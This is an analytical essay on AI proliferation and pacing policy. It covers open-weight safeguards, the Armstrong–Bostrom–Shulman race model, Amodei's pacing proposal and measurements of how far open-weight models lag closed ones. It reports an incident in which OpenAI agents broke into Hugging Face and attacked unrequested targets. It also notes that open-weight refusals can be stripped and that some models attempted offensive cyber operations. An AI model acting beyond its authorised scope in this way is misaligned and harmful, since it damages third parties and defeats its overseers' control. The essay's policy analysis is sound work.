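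The two agencies jointly assessed a third model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*.

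A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse as firmly as a closed one, so these results don't show that open-weight models must have weak refusals. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers with only its refusal training in place, while the American models also had whatever filters their developers normally use. People who download a model's weights don't get the developer's filters, and they can also remove the model's refusals, so the tests show the least help that GLM-5.2 might give an attacker.

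Complying with a hacking task isn't always a failure either. Security researchers develop attacks to find and fix weaknesses, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders. The biology results are harder to excuse this way.

### If attack always beats defence

One argument from an AI safety forum goes beyond restricting individual models. It rests on the assumptions that advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, and that at least one of them will have no affordable defence. Threats of retaliation might restrain two or three holders, but they become less reliable as the number of holders grows. The only option left is to stop the weapons from spreading, which requires an authority with a lasting advantage over everyone else.

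The author expects that authority to be the American and Chinese governments, acting together after each has taken over its leading AI companies. They might seize the whole AI supply chain and make sure every later system obeyed their restrictions. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and much else, but only in versions the authority had checked.

The drawback is that everyone else would live at the mercy of two governments, with inequality far greater than today's. The author accepts this because AI could make a good life for everyone very cheap. A few rulers who cared slightly about other people's welfare could then pay for it, and their weapons would be terrible enough to deter colleagues who wanted to stop them. He would prefer an arrangement that guaranteed everyone's rights from the start.

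The conclusion follows only if at least one such weapon exists and an authority can control it. Bostrom's paper leaves open whether such a weapon exists. The argument also treats the rulers' goodwill as a small requirement, but Cotton-Barratt worries that unchecked power erodes goodwill. A safe monopoly would need rulers who never used the weapons and never lost control of them. A monopoly therefore doesn't remove the risk from the least careful holder, although it leaves far fewer holders.

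### Releasing less, or more slowly

Most proposals are much milder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends releasing models in stages when the risks are tolerable only with precautions. A developer could first offer the model through its own service, or give vetted researchers and auditors access, while it decides whether to publish the weights. Anthropic also chose who got access to its model Mythos Preview. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that developers should not release a model at all if they cannot release it safely.

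It is hard to decide where that limit lies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one test, called marginal risk, which is how much a release would add to the danger from existing models and other technologies. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so the release probably added little danger.

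If every developer goes only slightly beyond the last, the test can miss a large increase in danger, because each release makes the next one look harmless. A fixed limit avoids this problem only if every developer able to cross it agrees not to. Costs make agreement harder even among closed developers. Amodei says that filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so a competitor could save money by leaving them out.

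Limits modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would be meant to make everyone stop. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other non-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed to have ever had one. But bomb-makers need rare materials that inspectors can track, while anyone can copy a file of model weights. The nearest equivalent in AI is the compute needed to train a strong model, which inspectors could monitor in large data centres. Monitoring compute would not let them recover weights that were already public.

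Bostrom also suggests a narrower approach for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Closed AI models already work much like this, because customers get a model's output without having a copy of the model.

### What advocates of openness reply

Advocates of open-weight AI answer that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Their favourite example is a July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) explains that the intruders were OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the guardrails of closed models blocked its investigation, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. An open letter published by deeplearning.ai, *when guardrails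 go wrong*, concludes that closed models caused the attack and then failed the defenders.

The case shows that a model can cause harm even when its weights are closed, and that safeguards can obstruct defenders. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, because closed developers could have given verified defenders a less restricted model, although Hugging Face would then have had to send sensitive data to another company.

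SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as saying that the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He may be right about their motives, but that wouldn't make wide access any less dangerous.

How much defenders gain from having the same tools as attackers depends on the kind of attack. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up in cybersecurity if they invest enough. He is much less hopeful about biology, because a disease spreads by itself, while responding to it requires organising detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. Giving attackers and defenders the same model could therefore be reasonable for cybersecurity but reckless for biology, and a general-purpose model may be good at both.

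Another reply is that secrecy hides faults. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published the workings of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. The same reasoning applies to a company that says its model is too dangerous for outsiders to examine. Independent researchers can study open weights without permission, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on them. Vetted access would allow some of this work on closed models, but the developer would usually choose who got access and what they could publish.

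## The case that a careful leader needs a lead

People who want a careful developer to be able to slow down see the capability gap as a safety margin. On this view, decentralisation that narrows the gap would make the leader more reckless, even if no rival ever misused a model.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

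A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the more careful it is, the easier it becomes for the second team to overtake it by cutting corners. The second team has two options:

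- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the second team, so the expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake, which requires a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than *d*. Its own AI then succeeds with a probability just under *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff.

Overtaking pays only if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose *s* = *d*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If *d* is at least as large as *e*, it can be completely safe. With *e* = 0.8, the results are:

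| Lead (*d*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and the leader's safety at 0.25, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to draw level. Winning that way would be worth 0.05, the same as losing (0.25 × 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.35, the second team could win with safety just under 0.15. Winning would then be worth almost 0.15 and losing only 0.07, so the second team would overtake.

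This is the most caution the leader can take and still stay ahead of a rival that understands the danger. A rival that thought the danger was imaginary might drop all its precautions, and the leader would then have to reduce *s* to *d* to stay in front. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster would be 40% instead of 25%.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more in the race and cutting corners counts for less, which always lowers the risk. Less enmity lowers it too. For *e* = 0.8 and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

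| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Only their own capability | 63.0% | 80.2% |
| Everyone's capability | 58.7% | 79.2% |

When all capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk by narrowing the lead. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is μ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, so it falls from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five. Decentralisation would have the same effect if it produced more developers near the top. A new developer too weak to come first or second would not affect the leader's choice.

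More teams mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, a result that surprised them. A team that knows it is nearly level with a rival has a strong reason to skimp on safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether doing so would change the result. Today's developers are closer to the case where capabilities are public, because testing firms rank their released models, although unreleased models remain hidden. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also get in the way of trust, which their formulas leave out. Teams that don't trust one another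 will find it hard to agree to slow down.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is what a safe winner does with its power. Only accidents count as disasters in the model, so a winner that kept perfect control of its AI and used it to rule everyone else would count as a success, and a race with one entrant would be perfectly safe. For people who fear a wide gap, rule by the winner is the main outcome to avoid.

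The model can represent rivals' fear only through *e*. If rivals expect the winner to dominate them, *e* is close to 1, and the leader needs a larger lead to be equally careful. A lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75 when *e* is 0.8, but only 0.6 when *e* is 1. A leader that wants to be able to act carefully therefore has a practical reason to limit its own future power in ways its rivals can check.

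Armstrong and colleagues also assign the lead at random, whereas real developers get ahead by moving fast. The racing therefore comes first, and the caution that is supposed to justify it comes later, if at all. The leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because nothing else in the model is worth using it for, but a company might prefer to use its lead to earn revenue.

The model also assumes a single finishing line, equal enmity between all teams, and one choice of safety level instead of a long series of adjustments. Its percentages are therefore no guide to the real chance of disaster. But the model does show that a leader can be pushed into recklessness even if it would much rather be careful, provided that winning matters enough and precautions slow it down enough.

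### Pacing and the lead over China

The argument became a practical proposal in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development to gain time for safety and security work. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

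Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
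2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

The lead over China limits how far the second step can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei expects those projects to neglect alignment. If they avoided disaster despite this, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

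Amodei therefore wants to protect the lead as well as use it. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had already argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

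A developer six months ahead can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before a rival that keeps its pace catches up. Either way, it gains six extra months. Amodei wants a year or two, but published measurements put Chinese models only some months behind American ones. Unless the true lead is much longer than the published one, getting the time he wants would also require widening the lead or persuading China to slow down.

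Those two aims conflict. Stan quotes the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to extend the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States is seeking "technological hegemony in AI". In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, chip restrictions may increase both *d* and *e*, and the leader's room for caution depends on the ratio of *d* to *e*.

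### "The Chinese won't pause"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. After the essay, President Trump went further and called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

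Bessent's reply is a good objection to America halting while China carries on, but Amodei's essay says that pacing does not mean halting training. Amodei also agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. They disagree over whether America has any lead to spare. If it does, the lead brings no safety unless America is willing to give some of it up. If it doesn't, Amodei's second step has to wait for his third. The effect of an American slowdown on China's progress also matters, since part of that progress may depend on American models.

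China's refusal may also be less firm than Bessent suggests. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering", but in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer says this response probably reflects the current rivalry. He thinks China may change its mind if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. By November, the White House had taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, but it would give each side some evidence of the other's problems.

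*Part 2* also proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases his answer on China as saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a more modest claim than a year or two of extra time, and easier to reconcile with a lead of months.

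### Burning a lead, or agreeing to slow down

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls the leader's strategy "burning a lead" in an essay on restraint in AI development. Its great advantage is that one careful developer can do it alone, without a treaty or an authority with power over every other developer. But it gives that developer only as much time as its lead contains, which may not be much if everyone is racing to get a lead of their own to burn.

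A developer without a lead could drop out of the race, put more of its resources into safety research and share the results, but the developers still in the race would go on creating the danger. Carlsmith therefore thinks that restraint by a single developer can easily be inadequate, and that competitors may need to slow down together. He is most optimistic about doing this within one country, where a government can make every company follow the same rules.

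Slowing down together has drawbacks that a leader mostly avoids if it slows down alone by using up its lead. An international scheme could concentrate power over AI in whoever ran it, particularly if it allowed some safety research to continue and had to decide who could do it. A badly designed scheme could let authoritarian states gain ground. Progress might also build up behind the restrictions and then reach a society that had not adapted to it. Carlsmith still wants governments and developers to build the ability to slow down, but he accepts that these drawbacks could sometimes outweigh the benefits, even when there is still a significant risk of losing control of AI.

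Carlsmith also questions whether competitors are bound to race. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy writer Samuel Hammond describes American developers as feeling locked into a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example with a different structure, in which a country believes that extinction has a 50% chance if it builds superintelligent AI first, a 60% chance if its competitor does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes.

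Payoffs make the example easier to follow. Suppose that the country values a world it leads at 1, a world its competitor leads at 0.2 (an enmity of 0.8, as before), a shared world halfway between at 0.6, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that it would win if it rushed. Its expected payoffs are then:

| | Competitor rushes | Competitor holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Country holds back | 0.08 | 0.54 |

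Rushing is much better if the competitor rushes, but holding back is slightly better if the competitor holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice as long as each side trusts the other to cooperate. If enmity rose above about 0.89, rushing would be better whatever the competitor did, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

In a stag hunt, a careful country needs trust more than it needs a lead, and assuming that the other side will race can make it do so. Bessent's statement could help bring about the behaviour he predicts. However, Carlsmith warns that one side may not believe in the danger at all. That side will rush regardless and has no reason to join an agreement, so a lead is most valuable against a competitor of this kind.

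The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further than Carlsmith in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. He argues that the danger is already so great that a developer should stop even if others don't, and that each developer that stops makes it easier for the next to do so. Irving accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree in August, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

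Trust also requires a way to check that others are slowing down. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development. Singer says the science of verifying such commitments is still at an early stage. Leicht adds that the industry has not agreed on what "paced" development means, and could measure it by capabilities, compute or how companies divide their resources. He thinks the risk would be almost as great as before if one major developer refused to take part.

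### Whether a lead will be there to spend

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (August 2025) objects that leads in AI do not last, so nobody can build one now and use it for safety later. A government that removes safety rules to get ahead gives up lasting protection for an advantage that rivals soon erase.

The objection is very damaging to a plan that starts with recklessness and promises caution afterwards. It is less damaging to a plan in which the leader slows down while still ahead, since even a temporary lead gives it some time. A few months could be valuable at the right point. Amodei's reason for rejecting a slowdown in 2023 implies that a month spent studying a nearly dangerous model is more useful than one spent studying a weak model. Each month would be more productive still if AI systems could do much of the safety research.

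But nobody knows when that point has come. A leader that expects greater dangers later has a reason to save its lead for them, and it can keep reasoning this way until a rival catches up. Faster progress makes the timing harder, because a three-month lead gives human researchers, evaluators and legislators only three months to work, however much more capable the models become in that time.

Trying to lead can also make the race faster. *Part 2* says that Anthropic can raise the industry's safety standards more effectively by leading, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company help it recruit staff and push others to copy them. He says this works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue that if Anthropic could improve standards from second place,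 the extra influence it gains by leading may not be worth the extra speed it adds to the race.

Developers' behaviour so far gives limited support to either side. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, even though it had strong competitors, so a developer can slow down without a comfortable lead. But the pause was only partial, and OpenAI released its much stronger GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says at other times it does not.

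### Every racer thinks it is the careful one

The case for giving a careful developer a lead also requires someone to know which developer is careful. Carlsmith lists expecting to be safer than a competitor as one of the reasons developers race. If three developers each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three would race if they followed the principle that the most careful should lead. Outsiders couldn't tell a developer that was right about itself from one that was wrong.

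Amodei's own essay shows how hard the judgement is. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Elsewhere he describes the Hugging Face break-in and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are evidence that American companies are not careful enough, though they may still be more careful than Chinese ones.

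Some of Anthropic's researchers are more critical. Jacob Coxon left the company in September and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger believes the company is trying its best, but says it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. A lead gives such a company time to look for a plan, but it may not find one before the lead runs out.

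In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their position whether or not they were sincere. This objection is stronger against the voluntary parts of Amodei's plan than against the legislation he proposed two months later, which would let governments set the rules.

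Embedded evaluators are a partial answer because they can inspect a developer's work, so others don't have to rely on the developer's opinion of its own caution. Anthropic has begun working with them. Evaluators can check whether one company keeps its promises, but they can't judge whether it is more careful than its rivals unless the rivals admit evaluators too.

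## How quickly capability has spread among laboratories and states

How quickly followers catch up determines how much time a careful leader can spend on safety and how soon dangerous abilities reach everyone else. Most measurements since 2025 put the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, between three and ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because the measurements use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

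### Epoch AI's general measure

For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI worked out how much earlier the leading model had been at the level of that day's best open-weight model, then averaged these lags. Because the scores on its index are uncertain, it resamples its benchmark results at random, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates every model's score each time. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it outscores that leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

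This rule favours followers, because an open-weight model can probably be worse than an earlier leader and still count as level with it. This happens more often when the data are noisier. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months under a stricter one, which required the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the earlier leader's.

The two rules can give different results for Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Under the strict rule, it was at least five months behind when it came out. But its true score could plausibly have been between 148 and 159, so the generous rule could match it with a later leader.

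The gap in points is more consistent with a lag of six months than with one of four. It averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), and at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise that far. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, also differ by 8 points.

Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. The first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months, so one late or early release could account for much of the difference.

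### Hacking ability

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to those for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a group of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The best known is a corporate network with about 20 machines, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

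In July 2026, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, from June. On the short tasks, it did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

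AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck partway through an attack lacks the skill for the next step or is bad at carrying out long plans.

These comparisons matched GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. A developer that was four months behind in June could still have had most of that jump left to make.

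When Kimi K3 came out in July, it was still behind the best models at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked it to build a working attack, or exploit, for each. It never built a full exploit, one that makes the target run the attacker's own code, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

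Other followers soon closed part of the gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities to build complete exploits by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. This comparison is of the type of ability, not of scores. According to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding weaknesses (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0% on one test, and 130 completed tasks against 247 on another).

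Epoch AI measured a longer lag for the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October 2026, and that closed models had reached that score 6 to 7 months earlier.

The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, and neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so the lag is roughly four months to Kimi's release in October, or roughly five to November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July. Followers therefore reproduced the spring's jump in about the time they had needed for smaller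 advances.

### One model with four different lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and its lag depends heavily on who measured it:

| Test | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's general tests | Level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |
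| UK AISI's 32-step network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last figure is a minimum because Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and was not the best model of its time at hacking.

In its evaluation of the model, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, on some of them and far behind on others:

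| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Anyone who tested only mathematics and science would have concluded that DeepSeek had almost caught up.

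CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

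V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times better. How visible this is depends on the difficulty of the task:

| GPT-5.5's chance of success | V4 Pro's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |

The difference in ability is the same in each row, but it looks small when the task is easy for both models. Most models now get nearly everything right on old benchmarks, so those benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

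### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight. For V4 Pro, it used only one benchmark for abstract reasoning and one for hacking, so two tests on which the model did badly made up 40% of the total. A different but equally reasonable weighting could have produced a shorter lag. CAISI had also run only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the overall score from those.

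CAISI's scores also differ from other evaluators' scores. It acknowledges that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, tend to be lower, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text a model may produce. On ARC-AGI-2, it gave Claude Opus 4.6 63% and GPT-5.5 79%, whereas the official scores are about 69% and 85%. CAISI averages the ARC-AGI-2 results differently, but this lowered the American models' scores too, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek came out so far behind.

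The amount of text a model is allowed to read and write matters most for long tasks. The Decoder reported a study by Lyptus Research in which, with a budget of two million tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours, and with ten million, tasks that take 10.5 hours. CAISI allowed about one million tokens for its hacking tasks. A tight budget could put either side at a disadvantage, depending on whose model needs more tokens for the same work. AISI repeated its short-task comparison with a budget twenty times larger and found that the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

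One model's lag may also differ from that of its country as a whole. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, but Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 only four days before it. By June, Artificial Analysis gave V4 Pro 44 points and GLM-5.2 51, according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2's general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

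CAISI is also an agency of one of the two rival governments. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI's figure of eight months is therefore better evidence than DeepSeek's figure of two, though the true figure for China as a whole could be a month or two shorter than CAISI's.

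### Public tests, private tests and real work

A study of 17 benchmarks, posted on an AI safety forum, compared how far open-weight models trail closed ones on public and private benchmarks. For most benchmarks, it set score thresholds five percentage points apart and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one, which gave about 110 comparisons. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

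The most likely explanation is heavier tuning to public tests, as Epoch AI suspects, though some of the questions may also have leaked into the training data. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. In CAISI's tests, it was 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 18 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. However, PortBench is also harder, which may explain part of the difference.

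The study's private results could exaggerate the lag in other ways. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies' versions sometimes perform worse than the developer's own. Developers of closed models may also have had some access to the questions on two of the private benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, made most of the decisions about which comparisons to include, although the researchers overruled it several times.

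The gap may look wider in ordinary work than on either kind of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

The gap also depends on the length of the task. In late 2025, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. On Cybench, where a model must take a series of actions to solve a hacking problem, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 73.5%. The Lyptus study, which measured ability by the length of task a model can handle, put open models 5.7 months behind in hacking. The task length that the best models can handle has been doubling in that same period, so open models could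 handle tasks about half as long.

### Gaps of a few per cent

Some reports make the gap between America and China sound almost negligible. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) cited reports, including one from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, that describe China as erasing the American lead this year.

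A 3% gap in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by the strict rule, yet it scored only 5% lower on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later.

Percentages are also arbitrary on scales that have no natural zero. V4 Pro's 800 points on CAISI's scale are 37% fewer than GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI had added 1,000 points to every score, the difference would be 20%. A lag in months doesn't depend on where the scale begins.

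### Whether followers are getting closer

The measurements disagree about the trend as well as the size of the lag:

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Hacking ability (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |
| Time to match the first model of a new kind (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months (reasoning models) | 4.8 to 6 months (agents) |

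The forum study found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since then on both public and private tests.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use new benchmarks for each, because old ones stop distinguishing between good models. They argue that a leader pulls ahead at the start of an era by discovering something new, and others then catch up by copying it. By their count, the time needed to catch up has halved with each era. Three eras are few for establishing a trend, and they chose the starting models themselves. If the era of agents began with GPT-5.2, which did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, the time fell only from 8.5 months to 6.

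Catch-up times measure how long followers take to match the first model of an era. By then the leader has usually released better models, so catch-up times can fall while followers' distance from the current leader holds steady or grows.

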